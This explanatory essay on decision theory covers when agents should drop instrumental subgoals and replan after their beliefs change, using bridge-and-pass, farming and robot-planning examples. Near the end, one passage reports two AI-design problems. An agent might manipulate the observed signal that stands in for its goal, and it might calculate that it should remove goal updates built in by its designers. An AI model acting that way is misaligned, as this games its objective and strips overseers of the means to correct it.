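# Instrumental Subgoals and Stale Plans: How an Agent Should Revise Its Route to a Goal When Its Beliefs Change

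## Goals, subgoals, plans and beliefs

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues only because it expects that doing so will help it reach another goal. A terminal goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which people manufacture because it is useful, not because they love making it.

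An agent pursues a subgoal because it believes the subgoal will help it reach a goal. When its beliefs change, that reason can disappear, and an agent that carries on regardless spends effort on something it wanted only as a means. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an everyday example. Someone who wants chocolate and knows that the supermarket sells it plans to drive there, which requires getting into the car, which requires finding the keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop. The person's reason for finding the keys, getting into the car and driving there is now gone, although the car and keys are unchanged.

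### The bridge and the pass

Suppose a traveller wants to reach a town, and being there is worth 100 to her. The mountain pass always works, but the time and effort it takes subtract 40 from that value. The bridge is quicker, but she needs a permit, which subtracts 10. Crossing subtracts another 10 if the bridge is open. If it is shut, she has to turn back and take the pass, which subtracts 50.

| What happens | Total cost | What remains of the 100 |
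|---|---|---|
| She takes the pass | 40 | 60 |
| She buys the permit and the bridge is open | 10 + 10 | 80 |
| She buys the permit and the bridge is shut | 10 + 50 | 40 |

Let p be the probability, in her eyes, that the bridge is open. Before she buys the permit, the bridge plan is worth

80p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 40p

and the pass is worth 60 whatever p is. At p = 0.9 the bridge plan is worth 76, so she sets off for the permit office. Getting the permit has become a subgoal. She has no other use for one.

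Her sum is an ordinary expected-utility calculation. For an action a with possible outcomes o,

EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a)

which means: multiply how good each outcome is by how probable it is given the action, and add the results. The U part holds her terminal goals (and what she minds paying). The P part comes from her world model, her beliefs about how the world is and what each action would lead to.

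*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out that this formula contains no subgoals. An agent with unlimited computing power could score every complete course of action and would never need to make getting a permit a goal. Real agents can't do this, because the number of possible courses grows exponentially with their length. Instead, they look for a stage that reliably leads to the goal and aim for that. *P₂B*, another LessWrong essay, describes this as passing the buck, usually to one's future self, who will be closer to the goal. A subgoal is therefore reasoning that the agent has saved for later, and it can go out of date.

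Suppose a hiker coming the other way tells the traveller that the river has flooded, and the traveller's p falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The bridge plan is now worth 48 and the pass is still worth 60, so she gives up 12 if she buys the permit and heads for the bridge anyway. The two plans are worth the same at p = 0.5.

A stale plan is one that an agent still follows even though another plan is better given its current beliefs. The loss from a stale plan is the value of the best available plan minus the value of the one the agent is following, both calculated from those beliefs. Here the loss is 60 − 48 = 12, averaged over the possible outcomes. The traveller has a one-in-five chance of finding the bridge open and ending up 20 better off than if she had taken the pass, and a four-in-five chance of ending up 20 worse off. The outcome alone therefore doesn't show whether she chose well. A shut bridge,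 for example, doesn't show that she chose badly if she set out believing the bridge was open with probability 0.9 and had no better information.

A plan is a chosen course of action towards a goal, often with subgoals as its stages, like "get the permit, walk to the bridge, cross". A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet, including a lowered barrier or a closed permit office. The value of a situation is the total net benefit the agent expects from that point on. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of how brains choose actions, uses much the same vocabulary: states, the actions available in them, the transitions between them, the immediate worth of each state, and a policy that maximises the long-run total.

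Once the traveller has paid for the permit, the 10 is a sunk cost, which no present choice can recover. Before she pays, she might telephone the bridge-keeper to ask whether the bridge is open. The value of information is the gain she can expect from learning something before choosing. At p = 0.2, a free and reliable answer is worth 4, because she would take the bridge in the one case in five when it is open and the pass otherwise, for an average of 64 instead of the 60 she would get by always taking the pass. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A permit would have option value if it stayed valid all summer.

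### Three ways to end up at a shut bridge

Suppose the traveller still goes to the permit office after the flood. She may not have heard the news, because the hiker took another path or she wasn't listening. She may have heard it but still believe that p is 0.9, because she distrusts hikers or didn't realise that a flood could affect the bridge. Or she may accept that p is now 0.2 but keep walking to the office because she hasn't recalculated the value of the bridge plan.

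An onlooker sees the same woman in the same queue in all three cases, but asking her about the bridge would distinguish them. If she missed the news, she has nothing to report. If she heard it but didn't update her beliefs, she can repeat the hiker's story but will still say the bridge is almost certainly open. If she updated her beliefs but didn't recompute her plan, she will say the bridge is probably shut and stay in the queue.

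Only the last traveller, who believes 0.2, has a stale plan in the strict sense. She already has everything she needs to choose correctly, and loses 12 because she hasn't done a short calculation. The other two are following the plan that their own beliefs favour, 76 against 60, and would get 76 again if they recalculated, so any fault lies in their attention or their beliefs.

She may hold both the new belief and the old plan because she is relying on a cached value, a stored estimate that an agent reuses without recomputing it from its world model. She remembers that the bridge is the good route (76) and has stopped thinking about why. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, a paper on how brains evaluate long sequences of actions, explains that agents store values because averaging over every future path often takes too much computation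 to be practical. The paper illustrates the drawback with temporal-difference learning, a method that adjusts stored values by trial and error. When the reward at the end of a path changes, such a learner can't correct the stored value of an early step without going through the experience again.

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* reports, from impression rather than measurement, that people rarely lose track of plans they made themselves. People who know that the chocolate is gone, for example, don't usually drive to the shop. But this is an easy case, because the chain is short, the shopper made the plan a minute ago, and the news is certain and total. An agent seems more likely to go wrong with the bridge plan, which still looks possible after a fall from 0.9 to 0.2.

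Designers of artificial agents have long separated noticing, believing and planning. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is a family of agent designs that grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human practical reasoning. In this model, an intention is a goal the agent has committed to. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a version in which percepts go to a belief revision function, which keeps them from contradicting the agent's existing beliefs. A separate function then generates options, and another filters them into intentions.

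Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, write the whole cycle out as a program. On every pass, the agent perceives, updates its beliefs, and then decides whether to reconsider, which means reopening the question of whether to go on with its present plan. If it reconsiders, it generates options, picks among them and, where the old plan no longer holds up, makes a new one. Otherwise, it performs the next action of its existing plan. Its beliefs can therefore be a second old while its plan is an hour old. Schut and Wooldridge intend this, because deliberation itself uses resources, and the agent should reconsider only when doing so is likely to change something. The traveller failed to reconsider when doing so would have helped.

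Classically, an agent should reconsider its plan after a failure, when an action turns out to be impossible or its result isn't the expected one. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) also starts from a disruption that makes some of a plan's actions impossible, and gives the agent three responses. It can repair the plan, changing the broken part and keeping the rest. It can replan, working out a new plan from the present situation. Or it can abandon the goal for some outside option, such as handing the problem to a human.

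But the bridge plan still works. The office sells permits, the road is dry, and if the bridge is shut, the plan still reaches the town by way of the pass. The plan is now just a worse choice than it was. A trigger that waits for failure would start replanning only at the barrier, after the agent had paid for the permit and made the walk. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a replanning trigger for robots, and this trigger can act sooner. It compares the current belief with the belief the plan was based on, and starts replanning when the robot's vision model contradicts that earlier belief persistently and with high confidence.

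Another approach is to record which facts each subtask depends on and to reconsider when one of them changes. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) presents such a system and calls it only a partial form of reconsideration, since it tracks only dependencies. The traveller could learn from a list of dependencies that the permit depends on the bridge being open, but not that the difference is worth 12.

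A belief can also be stale, which is a different problem from a stale plan. In *Ego2World* (2026), which turns cooking videos into simulated kitchens, the planning agent treats a belief as stale when it hasn't seen a needed object for more than a set number of steps, and then goes to look for the object. It asks a language model for a revised plan only after updating its beliefs. The revised plan keeps the finished steps and rewrites the rest. This order matters because a planner that works from old beliefs will tend to produce the old plan again.

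*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of formal theories of belief change, also distinguishes updating beliefs because the world has changed from revising them because of new information about the world as it already was. The traveller updates if a flood closed the bridge this morning, and revises if it closed weeks ago and she had misread the notice. The difference doesn't affect her choice of road, since the probability is 0.2 either way. It may matter for her other beliefs, because the misreading, unlike the flood, casts doubt on whatever else she took from the notice.

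### Changing the route and changing the goal

*Intention reconsideration in theory and practice* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 2000) describes a simulated robot, Milou, that has to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to a laboratory for testing. Milou heads for A first because it is nearer, but after about 20 seconds its sonar detects that the main door to A is closed. The navigation system scores how adequate the current plan is, and the score drops to 0. The system then finds a second route into A, through a corridor full of boxes, but this route scores 0.2. A separate deliberating program responds to the low score by reversing the order of the errands, and Milou turns round and heads for B.

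In the formal version, the robot Milou starts with three nested intentions: test the crisps, fetch the crisps, and take the short route to A. After the door, "go to B" replaces the lowest intention, the route to A, and the other two remain unchanged.

The traveller's case works the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on preferences, sets out a model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which an agent's preferences change although its evaluation of complete outcomes stays fixed. For the traveller those outcomes are worth 80, 40 and 60, before the hiker speaks and after. All that moves is the weight she puts on the 80 and the 40, and this is enough to reverse her preference between the roads. (Jeffrey's simple version covers only news that makes the agent certain of something. A shift from 0.9 to 0.2 needs a more general rule for updating, which the entry also mentions.)

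A change of terminal goal affects the values of the plans differently. Suppose she loses interest in the town, so that arriving is worth only 30. The value of each plan falls by 70. At p = 0.9 the bridge plan is then worth 6 and the pass −10, so the bridge is still better by 16. She has less reason to travel, but her ranking of the roads is the same. Her plan can also change while her goal stays the same. If the bridge collapsed and snow made the pass cost 120, she should give up the trip and stay at home, even though she would want to be in the town as much as before.

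An observer can't always tell whether a person's plan changed because her beliefs did or because her wants did. A woman who turns from the bridge road to the pass may have heard about the flood, or she may now prefer the mountains. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences and changing information (mostly prices and incomes) could explain much of what people call a change of taste, including addiction and fashion. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, hold that some wants change fundamentally, and not because the person has learned anything about something they already wanted. They give the example of a child who hoped to be a firefighter and now prefers to work as a tax accountant. Plans can also shift because time has passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who means to save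 for retirement but, whenever the time to save approaches, would rather spend the money. She drops a good plan without learning anything new, which is nearly the opposite of the traveller's mistake.

Separating the route from the goal also makes the standard less contentious. On the view that goes back to David Hume, a person can be irrational for having beliefs and preferences that don't fit together, but not for having a particular terminal goal. We can say that the traveller whose probability is 0.2 is in the wrong queue without deciding whether the town is worth visiting.

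### What theory, experiments and accident records can show

Theory provides that standard. Given the value of each outcome, the agent's beliefs and the resources each step uses, we can work out which plan is best and how much the agent loses by following another. Theory cannot establish whether any real agent chooses that way.

In an experiment, the experimenter can assign the goal, set the price of the pass, deliver the news at a chosen moment and watch what the subject does next. To tell a failure to update beliefs from a failure to recompute the plan, she usually has to measure what the subject believes as well as what it chooses. Experiments are artificial, though. Parsons and colleagues say that Milou's run illustrates their mechanism in a simulator and can't replace trials on a live robot.

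Accident records come from real situations rather than simplified ones, and they show the harm that pressing on can do when lives or ships are at stake. They are weaker evidence about causes, because investigators have to reconstruct what a pilot or captain believed when they already know the outcome. The records also leave out most of the people who kept to a stale plan and came to no harm, so they can't show how often people follow such plans or how often they do so safely.

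## How subgoals are chosen and when a change of belief removes them

### Working backwards from the goal

Means-ends analysis is a method of finding subgoals by comparing the present situation with the goal. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described an early program that used it, the General Problem Solver. The program looks for a difference between the present situation and the goal, then for an action that would reduce it. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a subgoal, which the program works on in the same way. Programmers call this kind of reasoning, from a goal back to what it requires, backward chaining.

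In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) designed a program for a robot that moves between places and pushes boxes. They describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before the robot can act, and its effects, the facts it adds to or deletes from the world model. For example, the robot can push a box from x to y only if the robot and the box are both at x. After the push, the program deletes the facts that they are at x and adds the facts that they are at y.

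In the worked example, the robot is at a, box B is at b and box C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. The program finds that pushing C would remove one of the differences. The robot can push C only from c, so being at c becomes a subgoal, which the robot can reach in one move. The program leaves C's destination open until it considers B, which the robot can push only from b. It then chooses b as C's destination, because pushing C there will leave the robot next to B. The finished plan is to go to c, push C to b, and push B to k.

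At each point in this search, the program keeps a list of goals. The main goal comes last, and every other entry is a precondition of some action that would help with the entry after it. "Robot at c" is on the list only because it is a precondition of pushing C. If C had been somewhere else in the world model from the start, the robot would still have had to push B to k, but it would not have needed to push C or visit c.

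The traveller can use the same backward chaining to work out that she needs a permit. She can reach the town by crossing the bridge, which requires the bridge to be open and a permit in her hand, and getting the permit requires a visit to the office. If she deletes "the bridge is open" from her world model and knows of no action that would open it, crossing is no longer possible and she has no use for the permit. But a fact in this scheme is either in the model or not, so the scheme can't represent a bridge that is open with probability 0.3. In that case, she needs to compare values to find out whether the permit is still worth having.

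### Places that every route passes through

Some subgoals are unavoidable. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) gives the example of a home divided into cells, where anyone walking from one particular cell to another has to cross the same two cells in between.

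The traveller's permit isn't a landmark, because she can take the pass without it. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a planning program that also uses disjunctive landmarks, which are sets of facts, at least one of which must be true at some point in every plan. "On the bridge or on the pass" is a disjunctive landmark. It depends on which routes exist, so it remains a landmark after the hiker's news about the flood, while the permit may no longer be a subgoal. If she became certain that the bridge was shut, being on the pass would become a landmark by itself.

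Landmarks also help a planner order its subgoals. Suppose the goal is a tower with block A on B and B on C. A planner that starts by putting A on B will have to take A off again to move B, so it should put B on C first.

Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore use approximations to find landmarks, then give them to an existing planning program as a series of smaller tasks. In tests on eight domains, this consistently sped up versions of a planner called FF, sometimes dramatically, and sped up another planner, LPG, in about half the domains. The resulting plans were usually slightly longer.

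### Subgoals that save thinking

People make the same trade-off when they choose subgoals that the task doesn't require. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who has to get from work to the post office and has rarely made that journey. She might first head for the café where she stops every morning, because she knows the way there and can easily work out the rest. This may not be the shortest route, but it takes less planning.

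Correa and colleagues propose judging subgoals by the length of the path to each one plus the time spent searching for that path. A good set of subgoals keeps this total low, on average, across all the journeys a person might have to make in an environment. Subgoals can greatly reduce the search. With three choices at each step, a planner that listed every sequence of eight steps would have 6,561 to examine. Given a good halfway point, it would have two sets of 81, or 162 in total.

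Whether a subgoal helps depends on how the agent searches. Correa and colleagues tested a midpoint subgoal on a simple grid. The subgoal reduced the work for a search that examines all the places one step away, then two steps away, and so on, but increased it for a random walk, because a random walk often reaches the goal without passing through the midpoint.

The experimenters drew 30 maps at random from the 11,117 possible connected maps of eight places, after excluding maps with too few long journeys. Of the 952 people who finished, they kept the 806 whose routes late in training averaged no more than 175% of the shortest length. Each participant learned one map by making 60 journeys on it. The screen showed the places in random order around a circle, so distances on the screen did not reveal which places were connected. During a journey, participants saw only the connections from where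 they were. Half the journeys were single steps, chosen to even out how often people visited each place. Otherwise, people might have picked a place as a subgoal simply because it was familiar.

The experimenters then asked about ten journeys, first which place the participant would visit on the way and later which place they would set as a subgoal. Finally, they asked which place the participant would choose for instant teleportation. Betweenness centrality, how often a place lies on the shortest paths between other places, predicted the answers best. When Correa and colleagues combined the theory with a search that explores paths to a gradually increasing depth, it came second, ahead of two rival theories that divide the map into regions. For the direct question about subgoals, a statistic measuring improvement over random guessing was 5,598 for betweenness, 5,183 for the theory, and 3,930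 and 3,679 for its rivals.

The link with what people did was weaker. When a participant had taken one of several equally short routes, that route agreed with the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a random choice among those routes. Correa and colleagues note that the minutes between the journey and the question probably weakened the connection. The instructions also suggested setting subgoals, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often people set them unprompted. The maps never changed, so the study leaves open whether people drop a subgoal when a path closes.

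Computing betweenness exactly means finding the shortest paths between all pairs of places, which participants are unlikely to have done. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, suggest that people could instead learn to favor high-betweenness places through experience. They trained small neural networks to predict shortest paths, including on the same 30 maps. The networks developed a preference for routes through these places, even though all equally short routes appeared equally often in training. The effect was small but consistent, and it didn't appear in networks trained on random walks. The preference was strongest early in training, and it sometimes led the networks to put a central place on a route where it didn't belong. A learner can therefore acquire a sensible subgoal without storing the reason for it.

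The program in *Beyond the Rational Player* (Hinrichs and Forbus, 2013) kept the reasons for its subgoals. It learned the strategy game Freeciv by building a model of which quantities influence which others. For example, a city's food supply depends on the food its land produces, which in turn depends on irrigation. The program turned each influence into a link between a goal and a subgoal. Recomputing these links for every decision was too slow, so the program stored them and added new ones as it revised its model. Looking up a link was about 36 to 250 times faster than recomputing it.

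A subgoal that exists to save effort can become useless even when the available routes stay the same. *A space of goals*, a paper on agents with limited information, mentions a mountaineering technique called aiming off. A walker in fog who heads straight for a footbridge may reach the stream and not know which way to turn. If she aims well to the left of the footbridge, she knows to turn right when she reaches the water. Aiming left is useful only because she can't see the footbridge, so once the fog lifts and she can see it, she should walk straight to it.

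### How value passes back from the goal

The mathematician Richard Bellman gave a general way to calculate what a situation is worth. The value of a situation is what the agent gets from the best action available now, less its cost, plus the average value of the situations that action may lead to. In symbols,

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where s is the present situation, a is an action, r(s, a) is the immediate benefit less cost, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The sum runs over all the possible next situations.

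The traveller can work this out from the end. Being in the town is worth 100. At the barrier, her situation is worth 100 − 10 = 90 if the bridge is open and 100 − 50 = 50 if it is shut. With a permit in her hand and the bridge ahead of her, she can expect

90p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 40p

and before she buys the permit she can expect 10 less, 40 + 40p, the same figure as before.

Buying the permit enters this calculation only as a cost of 10. The equation gives her nothing for owning it. A permit is worth having only because of the difference it makes to what comes next. Without one, she takes the pass and gets 60. With one, she can choose between the pass and the bridge, so the most she should pay for a permit is

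max(50 + 40p, 60) − 60

which comes to 26 when p is 0.9, to 2 when p is 0.3, and to nothing when p is 0.25 or less.

Now suppose the office won't issue a permit without a photograph. At p = 0.9, a photograph is worth up to 16 to her, because it lets her buy a permit worth 26 for 10. At p = 0.3, it is worth nothing, because she wouldn't pay 10 for a permit worth 2. Only her belief about the bridge, at the end of the chain, has changed, but this removes her reason to get the photograph at the beginning. A permit she already owned would still be worth 2, so the same change of belief can remove an early subgoal without removing a later one.

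Correa and colleagues use a version of Bellman's equation in which the agent chooses among subgoals instead of single actions. They set the value of the final goal to zero and assign a penalty to every step and every moment of searching. The value of a subgoal is then the negative of the total penalty that remains after the agent reaches it.

(How an agent that learns by trial and error passes values back along the chain is a further question, since it may have no world model to calculate from.)

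### Before and after the permit

The traveller should choose the bridge whenever it is worth at least as much as the pass. Assume that the permit office is in her own village, so the pass still costs 40 after she has been there, and that she expects no more news before she reaches the barrier. Before she buys the permit, the bridge is at least as good if

40 + 40p ≥ 60, so p ≥ 0.5

After she has bought it, the 10 is gone whichever road she takes, and the bridge is at least as good if

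50 + 40p ≥ 60, so p ≥ 0.25

| Probability that the bridge is open | Bridge, before buying | Bridge, after buying | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 76 | 86 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 52 | 62 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 58 | 60 |

At p = 0.3, she should drop the bridge plan if she hears the news on her way to the permit office, because the plan would lose her 8. If she hears it on her way out, she has already bought the permit and should keep the plan, which now gains her 2. At p = 0.2, she should take the pass in either case, but continuing with the stale plan would lose her only 2 once she has paid, instead of 12.

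The traveller keeps to the bridge because the remaining part of that plan has become cheaper, though her choice can look like the familiar mistake of carrying on because one has already paid. The calculation after the purchase leaves out what she paid, so the comparison would still be 62 against 60 if the permit had cost her 500 or a friend had given it to her. Someone who kept to the bridge because of the money spent would feel more bound by a permit that cost 500 than by a gift. Whether past costs ever deserve weight for their own sake is a separate dispute, and her choice doesn't depend on it.

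If the office will refund the full 10 for the permit, then at p = 0.3 she can return it and take the pass, which gives her 70, compared with 62 for the bridge. The threshold goes back up to 0.5 because she can again save the 10 by returning the permit. With a refund of f, the threshold is (10 + f)/40.

### Fixed plans and complete policies

The robot's plan for the boxes is a fixed sequence of actions. Nilsson and Fikes left plans with branches, which do one thing or another depending on what happens, for future work. The traveller could make a branching plan by writing a card before she leaves home:

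- Without a permit, buy one if p is at least 0.5, and otherwise take the pass.
- With a permit, walk to the bridge if p is at least 0.25, and otherwise take the pass.
- At the barrier, cross if the bridge is open, and otherwise turn back and take the pass.

The card is a complete policy for the situations in her model. When the hiker tells her about the flood and p falls to 0.3, the card already lists what to do, with or without a permit. If she turns away from the permit office, she is still following the policy she wrote that morning, though an onlooker would say that she had changed her plan. Replanning would give her the same answer, because she would be applying the same Bellman equation that produced each line of the card. This assumes that she still wants the same things and that her model allowed for this kind of news.

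A complete policy can also be better than a fixed plan that the agent revises when news arrives, because the policy takes account of the revision in advance. Suppose the traveller knows that the bridge-keeper will telephone after she has bought the permit but before she sets out, and will tell her for certain whether the bridge is open. If it is shut, she can take the pass straight away, at a cost of 40 instead of 50. Buying the permit is now worth

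90p + 60(1 − p) − 10 = 50 + 30p

and she should buy it if p is at least one third. At p = 0.4, the permit plan is worth 62 and the pass 60. A traveller who ignored the coming call would value the permit plan at 56 and take the pass. She might be very good at changing her mind when the telephone rang, but she wouldn't have a permit to use.

In a comment under *P₂B*, a reader points out that an optimal policy could in theory be a table, which would leave no planning to improve. Real agents can't write such a table, because even 20 yes-or-no facts give more than a million situations to cover. *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, a study in which people chose paths across a display, describes how quickly the work of planning grows. If each step offers two choices, looking d steps ahead means comparing 2ᵈ paths and adding up d numbers for each. That is 24 additions for three steps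 and 64 for four. An agent with limited computation can look further ahead if it recalculates less often, and people's choices in the study fitted such a trade-off. Similarly, for longer undertakings such as research, the Freeciv program picks the best first step, carries it out, and then plans again.

An agent needs to replan when its policy has no line for the situation it is in, or when that line came from a wrong model. If the traveller meets a man selling a boat, her card has no line about boats. If she finds that permits are valid only from the day after purchase, her card does have a line for a traveller with a permit, but she worked it out on a false assumption and has to redo it.

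### New roads and new concepts

When only a probability changes, the traveller can put the new p into her formula and read off the answer.

Discovering a new action adds an option. Suppose she learns of a ferry that leaves from her village and gets her to the town for a total cost of 25, making it worth 75. It sails too early to help someone coming back from a shut bridge. The bridge route now has to be worth at least 75 instead of 60, which requires a p of at least 0.875 before she buys the permit and at least 0.625 afterwards. If she believed that p was 0.8, she was right to head for the permit office, but now she should take the ferry, because it is worth 75 and the bridge route is worth 72. Everything she believed about the bridge is still true, so an agent that reconsidered only when one of the facts behind its plan changed would still buy the permit.

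News about probabilities can make her situation better or worse, but a new option can't make it worse, apart from the time she spends thinking about it, because she can ignore it. A new option can still remove a landmark. "On the bridge or on the pass" was a landmark because every route she knew to the town included one or the other, and the ferry route she then heard about includes neither.

A discovery can also undermine the concepts used to define the agent's goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose designers defined its goal in terms of its ontology, meaning the things and states that its model of the world contains. In the paper's example, an agent that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the motion of atoms. If it replaces classical physics with quantum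 mechanics, its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense. The agent then can't calculate which plan is best, because it can't assign values to the plans' outcomes, and Bellman's equation needs those values to calculate the values of earlier states.

This differs from finding that an instrumental subgoal was badly described. Suppose the traveller learns that "the town" is two settlements with the same name, on opposite banks of the river. If she was going there to see her sister, she can ask which settlement her sister lives in. But if being in the town was her terminal goal, she has no further goal to help her choose, and she can't work out which settlement the 100 belongs to just by learning more about them.

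De Blanc proposes translating the agent's old goal into its new model by matching the structure of the two models. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell when it is at either end, but the cells in between look alike. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc searches for a mapping between the two models' states that makes their predictions match as closely as possible, both for the results of moving left or right and for what the agent observes. Each new state then gets the value of the old state it corresponds to, or an average of the values if it corresponds to several.

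He ran the search ten times from random starting points. In the best result, the two ends of the new corridor matched the two ends of the old one, and the new middle cell was split almost equally between the two old middle cells. The goal became standing at the right-hand end, which is what most people would expect.

The corridor is an easy case because the goal is at an end and the agent can see the ends. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third cell of the four. De Blanc's translation would give a value of 1 to the fourth cell of the new corridor and about 0.5 to the third. This makes sense if the agent wanted to be one step from the right-hand end, but not if it wanted to be two steps from the left. The structure of the corridor can't show which goal the designers meant. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and says that it covers only a certain class of models and takes too much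 computation for large ones.

Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent observes, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers want certain changes in the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes writing the goal as specifications that will match the right objects in whatever model the agent learns. But if the learned model contains errors, the goal will too, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges. That work also describes a conflict that arises when designers build in regular updates to the goal. An update may look like a loss by the agent's current goal, so the agent might calculate that it should remove the updates.

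The line between a new concept and a changed probability isn't fixed, however. De Blanc suggests that a designer could give the agent probabilities for many possible ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before switching it on. If the agent had allowed for a corridor of five cells, finding the fifth would just change its probabilities, and its policy could already include the response. It would still need a new translation of the goal for any ontology its designers had left out.

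## Why an agent undervalues what it learns on the way

The traveller who expected the bridge-keeper's call could allow for it in her plan, because the call would come whatever she did. But often an agent can learn something only by taking a particular action. If it never takes that action, it may do badly even though it revises its plan after every observation.

### The untried crop

A farmer has ten seasons left on his lease. His usual crop earns 10 a season. A crop he has never grown would earn 14 a season if it suits his soil and 4 if it doesn't, and he thinks the two are equally likely. One season of growing it would show him which is true.

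Suppose he plans with fixed beliefs, calculating as if he will never know more than he does today. The new crop is then worth 9 a season, the average of 14 and 4, so he plants the usual one, which is worth 10. After the harvest he plans again, but he has learned nothing about the new crop by growing the usual one, so his estimates stay the same. He replans every season with correct arithmetic and still plants the usual crop each time, earning 100 in total.

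If he tries the new crop in the first season, he can then keep whichever crop is better. Half the time the new crop suits his soil and he earns 10 × 14 = 140. The other half, he earns 4 in the first season and goes back to the usual crop, for a total of 4 + 9 × 10 = 94. The average is 117.

He can't find this plan by looking further ahead if he assumes his beliefs will stay the same. He values the two crops at 9 and 10 a season, so the best fixed sequence is ten seasons of the usual crop. In the plan worth 117, what he plants in the second season depends on what he learns in the first. Judged by his own beliefs, planting only the usual crop is worth 17 less than that plan, even though none of those beliefs is out of date.

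### The skill that pays later

The farmer's neighbour sells milk, which also brings in 10 a season. She could make cheese instead. She would earn only 6 a season for the first three seasons, while she was learning, and 14 a season after that. Over ten seasons, cheese earns

3 × 6 + 7 × 14 = 116

and milk earns 100. She isn't uncertain about anything in this example. Her ability changes, and if she plans as though it won't, she sees 6 against 10 and never starts.

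Learning costs her 4 a season for three seasons and then gains her 4 a season, so she breaks even after six seasons, when milk and cheese have both earned 60. With k seasons of learning to go, she needs at least 2k seasons left to break even. After two seasons of learning, for example, she should continue if she has at least two seasons left. But if she replans then by comparing what cheese and milk earn now, she will see 6 against 10 again and give up one season before the skill starts to pay, so she would do better not to replan at all.

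She may also doubt that she will ever be good at it. Let q be the probability that she will, and suppose that otherwise she goes back to milk after three seasons. Cheese is then worth

18 + 7 × (14q + 10(1 − q)) = 88 + 28q

and she should try it if q is at least 3/7, or about 0.43.

Xiang and Gershman (2025), in *Modeling intrinsic motivation as reflective planning*, simulated a planner that treats its own competence as part of its situation. Competence runs from 1 to 100 and starts at 10. At each of 50 steps, the planner chooses a task and how much effort to put into it. Success on a harder task brings a larger reward, but effort carries a penalty. Effort improves competence most when the task is close to what the planner can already do.

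This planner learned quickly and kept improving. A second planner considered only the next reward and improved less, even though it worked from its latest competence at every step. A third assumed that its competence would never change, and it hardly improved. Xiang and Gershman wrote the rule by which competence grows, so the simulations don't establish why real people practise. But they show that a planner that isn't rewarded for improvement itself will still practise if it expects to use the skill, which would fit people's preference for goals on which they expect to improve.

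### Free information

Suppose an agronomist offers the farmer a free soil test that would show for certain whether the new crop suits his land. He could then plant the better crop from the start, earning 14 or 10 a season with equal probability. That averages 12 a season, or 120 in all, so the test is worth 20 to him. Trying the new crop gains him only 17, because he has to grow it for a season to find out whether it suits his land.

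The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information of this kind never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, and raises it if the information might change what the agent does. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage reached similar results before Good.

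The proof compares two calculations. Let U(a, e) be the expected utility of action a when the test gives result e. Then

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ U(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) U(a, e)

On the left, the agent sees the result and then picks the best action for it, while on the right it picks one action for all results. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has seen the result can still do what it would have done without it. For the farmer, the left side is 12 a season and the right side is 10. If he plans with fixed beliefs, he uses the right side even when he is offered a test, so he sees no reason to accept it.

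Good also applied the theorem to evidence an agent already has, by treating that evidence as a record and consulting the record as another observation. The traveller who knows the bridge is probably shut but stays in the queue for a permit is not using free evidence of this kind.

Uncertain news can still be worth having. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Paul Graves extended the proof to observations that, like the hiker's news, only shift a probability.

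But the proof holds only if the agent doesn't change the facts by looking. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and says he is sure it's dry because he has already lit it. The proof can also fail if other people react to what the agent learns, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) notes, crediting the economist Jack Hirshleifer. If the landlord hears that the soil is good and raises the rent, the farmer may wish he had refused the test.

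The agent must also expect to use the information well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain, and the worm will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner would be right to avoid the experiment.

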